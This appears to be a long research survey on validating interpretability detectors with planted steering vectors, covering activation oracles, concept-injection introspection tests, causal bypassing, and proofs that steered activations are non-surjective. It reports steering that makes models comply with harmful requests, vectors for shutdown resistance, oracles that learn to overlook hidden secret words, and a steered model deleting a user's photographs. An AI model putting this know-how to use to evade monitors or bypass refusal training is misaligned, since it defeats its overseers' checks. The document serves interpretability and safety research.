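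| The same recipe, with new examples | The recipe gives a stable direction | The direction depends on which examples went in |
| Only the trait's name, with a different recipe | The recipes agree on something, which may be the trait or a shared side effect | The recipes capture different things, or the trait has several directions |
| Any of the above, but the detector reads a later layer | The vector survives to that layer, or the model has responded to it | Later layers have changed it in a way the detector can't follow |
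| Nothing internal, because the detector reads only text | The model's writing shows the trait | The writing doesn't show the trait, or the reader missed it |

Building the detector from new examples does little to make it independent of the steering vector if those examples come from the same source. Braun and colleagues found that large contrast sets from the same source give nearly identical vectors, so the detector would still be almost the same as the steering vector. If flattering answers tend to be longer, both sets of examples will contain that difference, and a probe for length will pass as a detector of flattery.

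The test is much harder when the steering vector is made by a different method from the detector's direction. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) studied models that learn what a codename refers to, for example that "City 12345" is London. The obvious steering vector is the difference between the activations for "London" and for the codename. Vectors learned by training had the same effect, but their cosine similarity with the obvious vector was very low, and their similarity with each other was fairly low when training started from different random seeds. A detector that looks for only one of these directions could miss the others. Missing a planted trait for this reason is a useful warning, because a model that acquires the trait in training may not use the detector's direction either.

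Reading at a later layer often happens without any special effort, because the best layers for steering and detection can differ. Bajwa and Poesio found that the layer where steering works best can come well before the one where detection works best. But the extra layers do not remove the circularity by themselves, because the planted vector stays in the residual stream while later layers add their updates. Let u be the sum of the updates between the two layers without steering, and u' the same sum with steering. The probe's score then rises by

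α(w·v) + w·(u' − u)

The first term is the direct effect of the injection, and the second is the model's response to it. The experimenter knows α, w and v, and so can separate the two. If the score rises by 9 and the direct effect is 7.2, the model's response accounts for the other 1.8. If a detector still works after the experimenter subtracts αv from the later activations, it has detected part of the model's response.

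The model's response to a planted concept can also make the concept harder to read. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) injected vectors for 58 concepts at layer 12 of Qwen3-8B. They then used a second model, trained to describe activations in words, to name the concepts. This second model named them more reliably from activations at layer 12 or 18 than at layer 24, even though it had been trained on layer 24.

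A detector that reads only the model's text avoids the vector algebra, but testing it doesn't evaluate methods that use activations. Such a detector is most useful as a baseline. If a person can spot the planted flattery in the model's answers, detecting it with a probe doesn't show that looking inside the model helps. A text reader is also not always independent of the planted trait, because the judge's instructions may contain the same description of flattery that the experimenter used to write the contrast set.

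### Why a fail can be informative when a pass is not

Suppose, for illustration, that a good detector would pass a test on the same data 99% of the time and a poor one 95% of the time. A pass multiplies the odds that the detector is good by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, while a fail multiplies them by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. A fail is therefore much more informative than a pass, as it is whenever nearly every detector passes.

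Imaging researchers already use inverse crimes in this way. *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms* discusses electrical impedance tomography, which reconstructs the inside of an object from electrical measurements. A natural first test of a new program is to run it on data generated with the same model it uses for reconstruction. If the program fails, something is wrong with it. If it passes, the next step is to test it on data from an independent model.

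Wirgin argues that these tests are not always trivial. In one of his examples, a researcher tries to locate a mirror from the wave it reflects. Positions half a wavelength apart produce the same reflection, so even with a perfect model, infinitely many positions fit the data. Committing the inverse crime reveals this ambiguity, and measuring at a second frequency resolves it.

A set of steered models can similarly show whether a detector confuses one trait with another. An experimenter could plant flattery, cheerfulness and agreement in three copies of a model and run a probe for each trait on all three. Every probe should detect its own trait, which tells us little. But if the flattery probe responds just as strongly to planted cheerfulness, it can't distinguish the two, and we can learn this even though all the vectors were made by the same method.

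When a detector fails the test, the result still needs interpretation, because the steering may have been too weak. The implant ladder described earlier helps rule this out by measuring how strong an implant must be before the detector finds it.

### Methods that remove or correct a trait

The same argument applies to methods meant to remove an unwanted trait. If the method subtracts αv at the layer and tokens where the experimenter added it, the result is h + αv − αv = h, and the model runs exactly as it did without steering.

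*PERSONA*'s results show the difference between cancelling a planted trait and correcting one the model already had. Adding its vector for inventiveness at a strength of 1 raised the trait score from 63.3 to 88.4. Subtracting the vector from the steered model would return the score to 63.3 only because it cancels the addition. Subtracting it from the unsteered model lowered the score to 42.3, which shows that the vector can also reduce inventiveness that nobody planted.

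Projecting out v is even more circular, because it removes the planted vector at any strength. In the flattery example, the unsteered activation (1, 1, 0) and the steered activation (2, 1.5, 1) both become (0.33, 0.67, −0.67), so later layers receive the same input with or without steering.

With less overlap, however, removal is a much harder test than detection. If the method projects out its own direction w, and w and the planted direction v both have length 1, the part of the planted vector αv that remains has length α√(1 − (w·v)²).

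| Cosine between w and v | AUROC at a strength of 8 | Share of the planted vector's length that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | above 0.999 | 0% |
| 0.9 | above 0.999 | 44% |
| 0.3 | 0.955 | 95% |

A direction with a cosine of 0.3 to the planted vector seems to be a good detector, but removing that direction leaves the vector almost unchanged. Even at a cosine of 0.9, nearly half of the vector's length remains. An experimenter who has to use the same recipe for the planted and detector directions will therefore learn more from trying to remove the trait than from trying to detect it, as long as the two directions are not identical.

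Fine-tuning can also remove a steered trait, and it doesn't require knowing v. But if the model has a bias term in a suitable place, training can cancel the steering by learning a bias of −αv. Success would then show that training can learn a constant offset, which is much easier than changing a disposition spread across many weights.

### Methods that put activations into words

Some detectors do not look for a particular trait at all. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, make one by fine-tuning a copy of the model under study. They write a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" with placeholder tokens in front of it, and add the activations to be read at those tokens, after the oracle's second layer. For an activation x and the oracle's own activation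 h, the formula is

h' = h + ‖h‖ · x/‖x‖

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. The added vector therefore always has the same length as the activation it joins. The training data consist of about a million examples. The oracle answers questions about system prompts, answers yes-or-no questions about texts, and predicts the words before or after the place where the activations came from.

Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on models fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle for Gemma-2-9B named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Its training data included no activations from fine-tuned models.

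The third premise of the circularity argument does not apply to an oracle, because an oracle has no contrast set for flattery. Planting a vector also stops an oracle from finding the concept by reconstructing the prompt, because the prompt doesn't contain it. Oracles can score well on some other tests this way, a problem known as text inversion. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) showed that some earlier tests of such methods could be passed without any activations. On one set of factual questions, a trained activation reader for Llama 3 was right 64% of the time, and so was the same language model when given only the original text. Planting loses this advantage once the steered model has written about the concept, so the experimenter should read the activations before that happens or run the steered model on a fixed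 neutral text.

*Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) used steering vectors as labelled test items on a large scale. The method takes a direction and generates texts that should produce activations along it. During training, the model under study reads each text, and the reward is the highest cosine between the direction and any token's activation. Anyone can check a finished text in the same way, but not a description of the direction.

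They computed difference-of-means vectors for 334 concepts from AXBENCH in Qwen3.6-27B. For each vector, a judge model read eight of the generated texts and chose the concept from ten candidates. The second set contained 119 vectors trained to produce behaviours such as resisting shutdown. For these, the candidates were five behaviours and their opposites, so choosing the opposite of the correct behaviour counted as an error. The table includes natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation in words and are trained to make the description detailed enough for another model to reconstruct the activation.

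| Texts shown to the judge | Concepts identified | Behaviours identified |
|---|---|---|
| Texts from the new method | 95.8% | 83.7% |
| Descriptions from a natural language autoencoder | 92.8% | 85.7% |
| Best matches from a search of 10 million tokens | 61.4% | 51.3% |
| Texts from the steered model | 85.6% | 86.8% |
| Texts from an untrained copy given the same vector | 19.5% | 13.2% |

The concept test is fairly demanding because all the wrong candidates came from the same genre as the right answer, and vectors within a genre had a median cosine of 0.73. In our earlier example, a probe with that cosine would distinguish steered from unsteered activations with an AUROC above 0.999, so it would pass with the wrong concept. In the concept test, a method that captured only what the vectors have in common could do no better than chance.

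The similarity is high partly because all concepts in a genre share the same negative examples. In AXBENCH, GPT-4o mini writes the positive examples and the model to be steered writes the negative ones, so the vectors may also reflect which model wrote the text.

The untrained copy tests for a subtler form of circularity. The reader in this study is a fine-tuned copy of the model under study, so it might name the concept just because the injected vector steers it toward talking about that concept. The untrained copy received the vector in the same way but scored close to the 10% expected from guessing, so most of the reader's accuracy came from training.

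The answer key in the concept test is the topic of the contrast set, so a method can get full marks for a vector that doesn't visibly produce its concept. The steered model's texts revealed the concept less often than the new method did, even though De Schamphelaere and colleagues chose a strength at which steering worked well. The new method also received the vector by itself, whereas a detector of planted traits would have to find it within an ordinary activation.

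A method's skill at naming injected vectors is also a poor guide to the other abilities we want from it. Bazzani and Mossing tracked several abilities while they trained natural language autoencoders for 500 steps. The autoencoders got better at naming injected concepts for most of that time. Their ability to tell whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer stopped improving after about 100 steps, and their ability to reveal unstated mathematical reasoning declined. When Bazzani and Mossing rewarded the autoencoders for making true claims, accuracy rose but the ability to name injected concepts fell.

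These methods can fail for reasons unrelated to what they can read. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found that one oracle detected sycophancy with 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. It tended to answer "No" whatever the question, but when they compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No", its AUROC was 0.83.

An oracle can learn to overlook a concept. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained oracles on activations from models that were hiding a secret word. In one setting, an ordinary oracle named the word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for an oracle trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for one trained on a model with the same secret. Probes could still find the word inside the oracle that failed to name it. Training an oracle on a steered model might cause the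 same problem, since the planted vector would be present in every training example.

### Does the model rely on the direction?

Even when the detector and the steering vector come from different data, a direction can be good for both detection and steering without being what the model normally uses to produce the behaviour. Steering tests whether adding the direction is enough to produce the behaviour (sufficiency). To test whether the behaviour depends on the direction (necessity), an experimenter removes the direction and checks whether the behaviour stops.

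Suppose a model flatters the user whenever either of two numbers in its activation is above 1. In ordinary flattery both numbers are 2, and in plain answers both are 0. A probe that reads only the first number separates flattery from plain answers perfectly, and raising that number from 0 to 2 makes the model flatter the user. But if we set the first number to 0 during ordinary flattery, the second is still 2 and the flattery continues. The probe would also miss flattery caused by the second number alone.

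Two results from earlier sections show that models can depend on some real directions much more than on others. Removing refusal directions stopped most refusals in the models that Glass and colleagues edited, so those models depended on those directions. Removing the preference direction hardly affected Gemma's choices, even though Gilg and colleagues could control those choices by steering along it.

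The direction that best detects a trait is not always the one that steers it best. Bajwa and Poesio compared directions found by logistic regression and by the difference of means in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For deception and for recognising high-stakes situations, logistic regression gave the better detector and the difference of means the better steering vector. For sycophancy the reverse was true, which they attribute partly to the data.

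A necessity test on a steered model would be circular. The experimenter created the trait by adding v, so removing v at the steered layer removes the trait. The test has to use flattery that the unsteered model produces. Even then, a negative result is not conclusive, because later layers may rebuild the direction after the experimenter removes it. A positive result needs a control, since removing a direction can damage the model in ways that reduce flattery along with other behaviors. Removing a rival trait's direction, computed by the same method, would show how much of the drop in flattery is specific to the flattery direction.

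## What have experiments with injected concepts shown?

Concept injection, the method of Lindsey's "all caps" experiment, is the most developed use of a planted vector as a known answer. The experimenter injects a concept and the model has to report which one it was, so the model itself is the detector. Because this detector isn't a probe built from the contrast set, it has no built-in overlap with the planted direction. But the added vector also influences what the model writes afterwards, including its report, so the model can give the right answer without having read its own internal state.

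### Lindsey's experiment

Lindsey, who first published the design in October 2025, made vectors for 50 nouns such as "bread", "dust" and "secrecy". To make each vector, he asked the model to talk about the noun, recorded the activation just before the reply, and subtracted the average activation for other words. He then told the model that he could inject thoughts into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On injection trials, he added the vector from just before this question until the end of the reply, while on control trials he added nothing.

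A reply counted as a success if it was coherent, claimed to detect an injected thought, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept. The order matters because a steered model that has already written about the ocean for no reason could infer the injection from its own text. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. None of the Claude models in public use at the time claimed to detect anything in 100 control trials.

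Even when the model fails to report an injected vector correctly, the vector can affect its text. With the "ocean" vector, the model once denied detecting a thought and added that the ocean remained calm. At high strengths it lost track of the question, and the "dust" vector made it describe a speck of dust as if it could see one. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining injection, the share of affirmative answers rose from 20% to 42%. But he judged only 2 of the 50 answers suggestive of introspection, so counting every "yes" would have greatly overstated the result.

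Random vectors were harder to notice than concept vectors. Opus 4.1 reported an injection on 9 of 100 trials when the random vector had the same length as a concept vector at strength 8, four times the strength Lindsey normally used. The concepts it claimed to notice followed no pattern. On such trials the experimenter can still mark a "yes" as correct, but there is no correct concept to compare with the model's guess.

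In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as the model's own reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident, but if he also injected the "bread" vector into the activations before that reply, it tended to accept the word as intentional. The experimenter knows that the model never chose the word and that "bread" was active beforehand, but whether the model's answer is correct still depends on what we count as an intention.

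### Detecting an injection and naming it

Lindsey's success rate combines two abilities, detecting an injection and naming the injected concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (the study of 500 concept vectors in Gemma3-27B mentioned earlier) measured them separately. To test naming alone, the researchers started the model's reply with a sentence claiming detection and let the model fill in the concept. Detection worked best when they injected the vector in the middle layers, whereas naming improved towards the late layers. We would expect this if naming partly bypasses detection, because a "bread" vector added shortly before the output directly promotes the word "bread".

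The researchers also traced how detection works. By default, a set of "gate" features in the later layers promotes the answer "No". An injected vector activates many weaker features just after the injection layer, and these suppress the gate features. When the researchers reset the most important gate features to their values without injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%, but naming fell only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Detection and naming therefore rely on largely different parts of the network.

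Detection also depends on training. Before it was trained as an assistant, Gemma claimed to detect a thought about as often without an injection (42%) as with one (about 40%). In OLMo-3.1-32B, the ability appeared only at the preference training stage, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. Later training can also suppress detection. Removing the refusal direction from Gemma raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. A trained bias vector raised detection by 75 percentage points on new concepts without adding false positives. An ordinary assistant may therefore deny having a planted trait because of its training rather than because it lacks information.

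Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that models mostly detect that something is unusual without knowing what it is. They injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Averaged over strengths, Qwen detected up to 54% of injections at the best layer but never named more than 14% correctly at any layer. (These rates leave out incoherent replies.)

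Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple". Both models tended to guess concrete, pleasant and common words rather than words that resembled the injected concept, such as "river" for "ocean". If the models had partial access to the content, even their wrong guesses should resemble the concept.

The timing of the names also suggests guessing. Wrong names appeared about 12 words into Qwen's reply, while correct ones appeared after about 15 words at one injection layer and 43 at another. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped steering at the end of the question, detection hardly changed, but at later injection layers the model mentioned the correct concept much less often. So the model often seems to name the concept correctly only if steering continues while it writes.

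### Injections that have already ended

A vector can't directly make the model output a word if it is removed before the model answers. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model during a first exchange with prewritten text. They then removed the vector and asked the model about the injection. The only remaining trace was in the stored results of the earlier computation, which a transformer uses when it processes later tokens.

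The injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3% when the prompt asked a plain question. When the prompt also explained how a model could access its earlier states and summarised Lindsey's findings, the injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%. Information about the injection was present in both cases. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues read the intermediate layers as if they were the output and found a strong "yes" signal near layer 60 of 64, which the last few layers weakened.

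The effect of the explanation varies between models. In Llama-3.3-70B, it lowered accuracy from 75% to 38%. Qwen did about as well when the prompt wrongly claimed that the researchers had fine-tuned its weights. It apparently could not tell which kind of intervention it was reporting, so a "yes" answer does not show that a model can distinguish a steered trait from a trained one.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also tested whether the model could choose the injected concept from a list of nine. They measured success in bits of mutual information. The score is zero if the answers are unrelated to the injected concepts and log₂ 9, or 3.17, if the answers identify every concept. The best of 24 prompts gave 1.66 bits when the answers were read from a late layer. The model almost always recognised "programming" but never recognised "cats" or "bread".

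Random guessing can't explain this result, but Lederman and Mahowald doubt that it shows recognition. The earlier steering may leave "programming" more active in the stored results, which would make the model more likely to pick that option whatever the question was.

### Causal bypassing

Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, call this problem causal bypassing. A report counts as introspection only if it depends on the internal state it describes. In causal bypassing, the experimenter's intervention produces both the state and an accurate report, but the report does not depend on the state. For example, a "bread" vector may make the model say it is thinking about bread simply because the vector makes it talk about bread.

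Morris and Plunkett considered detection much better evidence than naming, because a "bread" vector has no obvious connection with the idea of being injected. A commenter on their post disagreed, arguing that a steered model might claim to detect a thought because this gives it a chance to mention the injected concept. The commenter compared the model to a playwright who has bet that he can work the word "aardvark" into a play. If a doctor in the play asks a patient whether he sees anything, the playwright will have the patient say "yes" so that he can mention an aardvark. Morris and Plunkett added a note accepting that detection may have this problem too.

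Lindsey tested this explanation by asking the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so it could now mention "bread" whether or not it claimed a detection. Opus 4.1 still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* went further with a prompt that rewarded detection but penalised mentioning any concept, and the models still detected some injections without false positives. These results make the playwright explanation unlikely as a full account of detection, but they don't show whether it explains how models name the concept.

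### Does the vector just make the model say yes?

A simpler kind of bypassing would be for the injection to make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey checked this by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers.

This control can miss a bias toward "yes". Suppose an injection raises the score of "yes" by 2 relative to "no" on every question. If the model initially gives "yes" a probability of 20%, the probability rises to 65%. If it starts at 0.01%, as it might when the question is whether humans can breathe underwater, it rises only to 0.07%. The bias is the same in both cases, but the model would still almost always answer "no" to the second question.

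Comparing the scores themselves is therefore better. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) did this in Llama-3.1-8B for 40 combinations of layer and injection strength. Injection changed the relative score of "yes" by almost exactly the same amount on the introspection question as on questions with an obvious "no" (correlation 0.999, average difference −0.006), so this model's "yes" answers gave no evidence of introspection.

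The larger models that Lederman and Mahowald studied behaved differently. Injection often raised the odds of "yes" in the middle layers by a factor of 10 to 1,000, even on trials where the model finally answered "no". A general bias toward "yes" can't explain this increase, because injection lowered the odds of "yes" on simple factual questions.

A bias toward "yes" can also be limited to questions that resemble the introspection question. At many layers, Qwen said "yes" as often when Lederman and Mahowald asked whether another model had received an injection as when they asked about Qwen itself. At one layer where the two rates differed, the steered model claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of coherent replies and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16%. Detection rates were higher than these, but part of each detection rate must come from the model's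 tendency to accept strange suggestions while steered.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found a similar effect on questions that confuse the model even without steering, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Injection shifted its answers to these by up to 26 percentage points, sometimes more than it shifted its answers about injection. A good control question should therefore be one the model is about as unsure of as the question being tested.

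### Asking where the vector is

Another solution is to avoid yes-or-no questions. In *Introspection via localization*, Godet (2025) proposed asking the model where in the text the injected thought is. Hahami and colleagues did this with numbered sentences, adding the vector to the tokens of one sentence and asking the model which one it was. A general push towards "yes" can't favour sentence 4 over sentence 7, and they repeated the test for every position, which cancels any preference for a particular number.

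The 8-billion-parameter Llama, whose "yes" answers had been uninformative, identified which of five sentences had received the injection about 88% of the time at its best setting (chance is 20%). Averaged over many layers and strengths, it identified the right sentence out of ten only 17% of the time (chance is 10%). The model can use information about an injection, but only in some cases.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, added the option "none" and read the answer from the model's first output token, so the model could not infer the answer from text it had already written. With ten possible positions, three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters identified the correct position on 44–66% of injected trials and correctly chose "none" on 63–89% of trials without injection. These figures are for favourable cases, because Zou and colleagues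 kept only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in a preliminary test. With random vectors of the same length, the proportion of all trials answered correctly was below chance. Accuracy was also low when the concept's word was written at a position and nothing was injected.

Zou and colleagues could explain much of this behaviour with a few attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. One group of heads influences whether the model reports a position at all. One or two heads in a later layer help choose the position by attending to the token just after the injected one. When the researchers redirected those heads to another candidate, that candidate became the most common answer on average, although the vector had not moved.

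Localization is therefore good evidence that a report depends on an internal disturbance. But a model can pass without knowing what the disturbance means.

### Training models to notice steering

In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) tested whether fine-tuning could make models detect injected concepts reliably. They trained seven models on 500 concepts, using examples with an injected concept, a random vector or no injection, then tested them on 121 new concepts. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections, up from 7.9% before training, and named 71.2% of the concepts, with no false positives.

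The trained ability depends on the kind of vector used in training, which was a difference of means. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B when Rivera and Africa computed vectors with other methods and scaled them all to the same length.

| How they computed the vector | Cosine with the difference of means | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 1.00 | 89% |
| Weights of a logistic-regression probe | 0.86 | 91% |
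| Weights of a ridge-regression probe | 0.70 | 64% |
| First principal component | 0.29 | 1% |
| Random direction | 0.00 | 0% |

The model had learned to recognise a family of directions, so the circularity argument applies to it as it does to a probe.

Noticing the vector did not help the models resist it. Rivera and Africa steered five models towards wrong answers to 150 factual questions. In all five, the steering succeeded more often after detection training, by 4 to 25 percentage points. One reason is that strong steering often turned the original models' answers into nonsense, while the trained models gave the wrong answer fluently. Detection training also damaged other abilities. Gemma's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 74% to 51%.

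Hahami and colleagues preserved general abilities better when they trained models to locate the disturbed sentence. With ten sentences, the average accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama rose from 9.6% to 60.6%. Training on random vectors raised it only to 14.9%. They also report that the skill transferred to judging which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, but the model's best average on that task was 52%, about the same as guessing.

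### A pain vector that models do not report

These experiments mostly used nouns, but a planted trait is closer to a mood or an attitude. Ferrara's *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (November 2026) used a direction that Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had computed by contrasting descriptions of pain with descriptions of fear, sadness and other states. Ferrara tested Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5 models, the Qwen models both with and without an adapter (a small set of extra weights) that removes their trained denial of having feelings. He measured dose as the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of an activation. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had used a dose of about 0.6.

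Ferrara steered each model while it did a neutral task. In a new turn, he asked whether anything had changed and offered five answers: pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional content, or nothing. He also showed the model the same conversation without the vector. Any clues in its steered writing were available in both conditions, so the comparison isolates what the model could report from its activations alone.

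Steering made almost no difference to whether the smaller models named pain. Ferrara tested 36 combinations of model, question wording and steering strength, and in 35 of them the model never named pain. In the other, Llama named it in 4 of 120 trials at the highest strength, and in 3 of the same 120 when given only the text.

The vector was no longer acting on new tokens when the model gave these reports, so Ferrara also tried keeping it on during the question and answer. At a dose of about 0.6, no model named pain in more than 1.9% of its reports. At 1.5, the models often stopped answering the question and wrote as if they were in the injected state. One Qwen model, asked how it felt, began "I am so damned worthless". Llama named pain in 38% of its reports, which would look like a success by the standards of earlier experiments.

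But Ferrara had also asked the steered models to judge the emotional tone of a neutral passage by someone else, and Llama's judgements named pain in 38% of trials too. The vector made Llama detect or write about pain whatever the subject, so its self-reports at this dose are no evidence that it had recognised its own state. The test can give a positive result for other emotions, such as fear. With a fear vector at the same dose, the smaller Qwen model named fear in 37% of its reports about itself but only 8% of its judgements of the neutral passage.

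In a further control, an unsteered model read the steered answers as if someone else had written them. Across the five configurations, it identified pain in 15–79% of the answers written at the highest dose. An outside reader could recognise an emotion that the steered model did not report. A correct self-report would therefore not by itself show that the steered model had used anything beyond its own text.

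The next table collects results for Qwen2.5-32B without the adapter. The doses differ between rows, but the injected direction is always the same.

| What the experimenter examines | Result with the pain vector |
|---|---|
| The model's report in a later turn | Names pain in none of 1,440 trials |
| Its report while the vector is still on, at the highest dose | Names pain in 2% of trials, compared with 7% for the neutral passage |
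| An unsteered model's reading of the steered text | Finds pain in 20% of answers and sadness in 48% |
| A linear probe just before the report | Distinguishes the pain vector from the sadness vector almost perfectly |
| The reports of a copy trained to name injected states | Correct on all held-out tasks |
| A choice between deleting the user's photographs and turning on a lamp | Deletes the photographs in 80% of trials, compared with 29% for sadness |

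An experimenter who trusted the first row would conclude that the state was absent, while the last three rows suggest that it was strong and consequential. However, the probe and the trained copy only had to distinguish vectors that Ferrara had injected, and the training generalised poorly. When he trained the smaller Qwen model on six directions and tested it on five others, it named the new ones correctly in at most 6% of trials and called sadness "pain" every time. The behavioural result also depended on what the other button did. When it did nothing, the sadness vector made the larger model delete the photographs as often as the pain vector did.

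The name "pain" may be part of the problem. When Llama continued the phrase "I feel:" under the pain vector at a dose of 0.6, 9 of 10 completions contained words such as "guilty" or "worthless". None of the 160 completions in the test, across all vectors and doses, mentioned physical pain. "Shame" might have been a more accurate report than "pain", but it was not among the options, so a model that correctly described the vector's effects could be wrong according to the answer key.

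### Ratings that respond to steering

Researchers sometimes ask models to rate their states with a number, which seems easier to check than free text. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, studied ratings of wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They built a probe for each state from responses given under opposite instructions, much as others build persona vectors. They then asked questions such as how happy the model was, from 0 to 9, at every turn of 100 conversations.

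Steering along a probe's direction changed the corresponding rating as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and state. On average, the rating changed by 0.9 to 2.1 points between negative and positive steering, depending on the state. In the two smallest Llama models, Martorell and Bianchi also tried 20 random directions of the same length, and the probe's direction had a larger effect than all 20 in 4 of 8 cases.

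In ordinary conversations, the ratings were a poor measure of the model's state before the question, although this test alone would suggest that they are rough but usable. Where a rating and a probe were positively related, the probe's score on the preceding response explained an average of 2% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 14% for its score at the start of the answer. Over the ten turns, the average ratings for wellbeing, interest and focus rose while the corresponding probe scores fell.

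Asking the question changes the probe score. The score at the start of the rating answer differed by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from the score at the start of a normal next reply. A question about the length of the previous response, which has nothing to do with feelings, shifted the score just as much. Some of this shift may reflect the model preparing to write a number, since the same activations have to produce the answer.

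The ratings were not specific to the state in the question either. A rating was more strongly related to the probe for that state than to the other three probes in only 9 of 32 cases, and choosing at random would give 8 on average. A finer comparison did find that ratings were slightly more related to the matching probe. The models' ratings of their own states also resembled their ratings of the user's. Larger models distinguished better between themselves and the user, but their ratings were no more specific to the matching probe.

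Suppose an experimenter planted happiness to validate the happiness rating. They would know the exact vector, and in most of these models the rating would rise. That would show that the rating responds to the vector, but not that it measures happiness, because planting interest might raise it too. The same applies to a questionnaire or interview about a planted value such as kindness. Before treating the score as a measure of kindness, an experimenter should check that it doesn't change when they plant cheerfulness, that the steered model doesn't attribute the same kindness to a stranger, and that the score tracks differences in kindness that nobody planted.

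## Are steered states like states the model reaches by itself?

Steering can produce activations that a model would never produce unaided, and this can mislead a test in either direction. In the flattery example, the flattering answers in the contrast set score between 2.3 and 4.7 along the flattery direction, but steering at a strength of 2 takes an activation to 7. A detector that flags every score above 6 would catch the steered model and miss all three real flattering answers. A detector that had learned to expect scores between 2 and 5 might do the reverse. (Models that notice an injection may also be reacting to activations this unusual.)

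### No prompt produces exactly the same state

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that a steered activation almost surely equals no activation that a prompt can produce. A function is surjective if its outputs cover the whole target space. The function from prompts to activations isn't surjective, because there are only countably many prompts but uncountably many points in a continuous space. For example, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ prompts of ten tokens, which produce at most 10⁵⁰ separate points with gaps between them.

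Counting shows that gaps exist, but not that steering lands in one. For that, Mishra and colleagues consider the squared distance between a steered activation h + αv and the activation p that some other prompt produces:

g(Θ) = ‖p − (h + αv)‖²

Θ stands for the model's weights. If the network is built from smooth functions, g is real-analytic in the weights, which means it equals a power series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of probability zero, much as a polynomial has only a few roots unless it is zero everywhere. So if the two activations differ at one setting of the weights, they differ at almost all settings, and Mishra and colleagues construct settings where they differ. The probability of a match is therefore zero for each pair of prompts. Because there are only countably many pairs, the probability that any of them matches is also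 zero.

The proof covers random vectors first and then differences of means, which need a separate argument because the vector depends on the weights. An adversary could choose a vector that moves one natural activation exactly onto another, but the match almost surely fails at the next token.

The proofs assume that the initial weights were random and that training took a finite number of steps. Each side of the contrast set must contain at least two prompts, the prompts must not all have the same length, and the prompts on one side must not all have the same token at any position. Chat prompts break the last condition as worded because they all open with the same special tokens, but this gap looks fixable. The proofs also treat activations as exact real numbers, so they don't cover rounding on real hardware.

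Mishra and colleagues subtracted a refusal direction or added an "evil" persona vector in small versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma (0.5 to 1 billion parameters), with ten test prompts for each. They then ran an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations by trying every token at the first position, keeping the one whose activation matches, and moving on to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations but failed at the first token on every steered one. This failure was almost certain in advance, because the activation at the first position depends only on the first token, so the algorithm had just one candidate activation per token in the vocabulary. When they took the nearest token instead of requiring a match, they mostly got the original prompt back, and the model answered it as if nobody had steered it.

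Mishra and colleagues also tried longer prompts, showing the Llama model up to 64 examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. With 32 or more examples, the model began to comply, but its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples. They conclude that examples and steering overcome refusal by different means. They may be right, but a long prompt changes activations for many reasons unrelated to refusal, so the growing distance is weak evidence for their conclusion.

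Their comparison of behaviour is more informative. Forcing a reply to start with "Here" made six ordinary models comply with 77–99.7% of harmful requests. A seventh model, trained to withstand attacks on its activations, complied with none, but steering raised its compliance to 91%. Steering can therefore bring out behaviour that this prompt attack does not, although another prompt might.

### Exact matches, distances and hidden pathways

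Exact equality is a very strict standard. The theorem holds even at a steering strength of 0.000001, which would not change a single answer. It also doesn't establish how close a steered state is to the nearest state the model reaches by itself. Similarly, almost no number is a fraction, yet every number has fractions as close to it as we like. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work.

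Steering at a single layer adds αv to the activation that the same text would produce without steering, so the steered state is never farther than the length of αv from a natural one. This also explains why the nearest tokens usually spelled out the original prompt. Whether a steered state counts as close to natural ones depends on how long αv is compared with the changes in activation that occur naturally.

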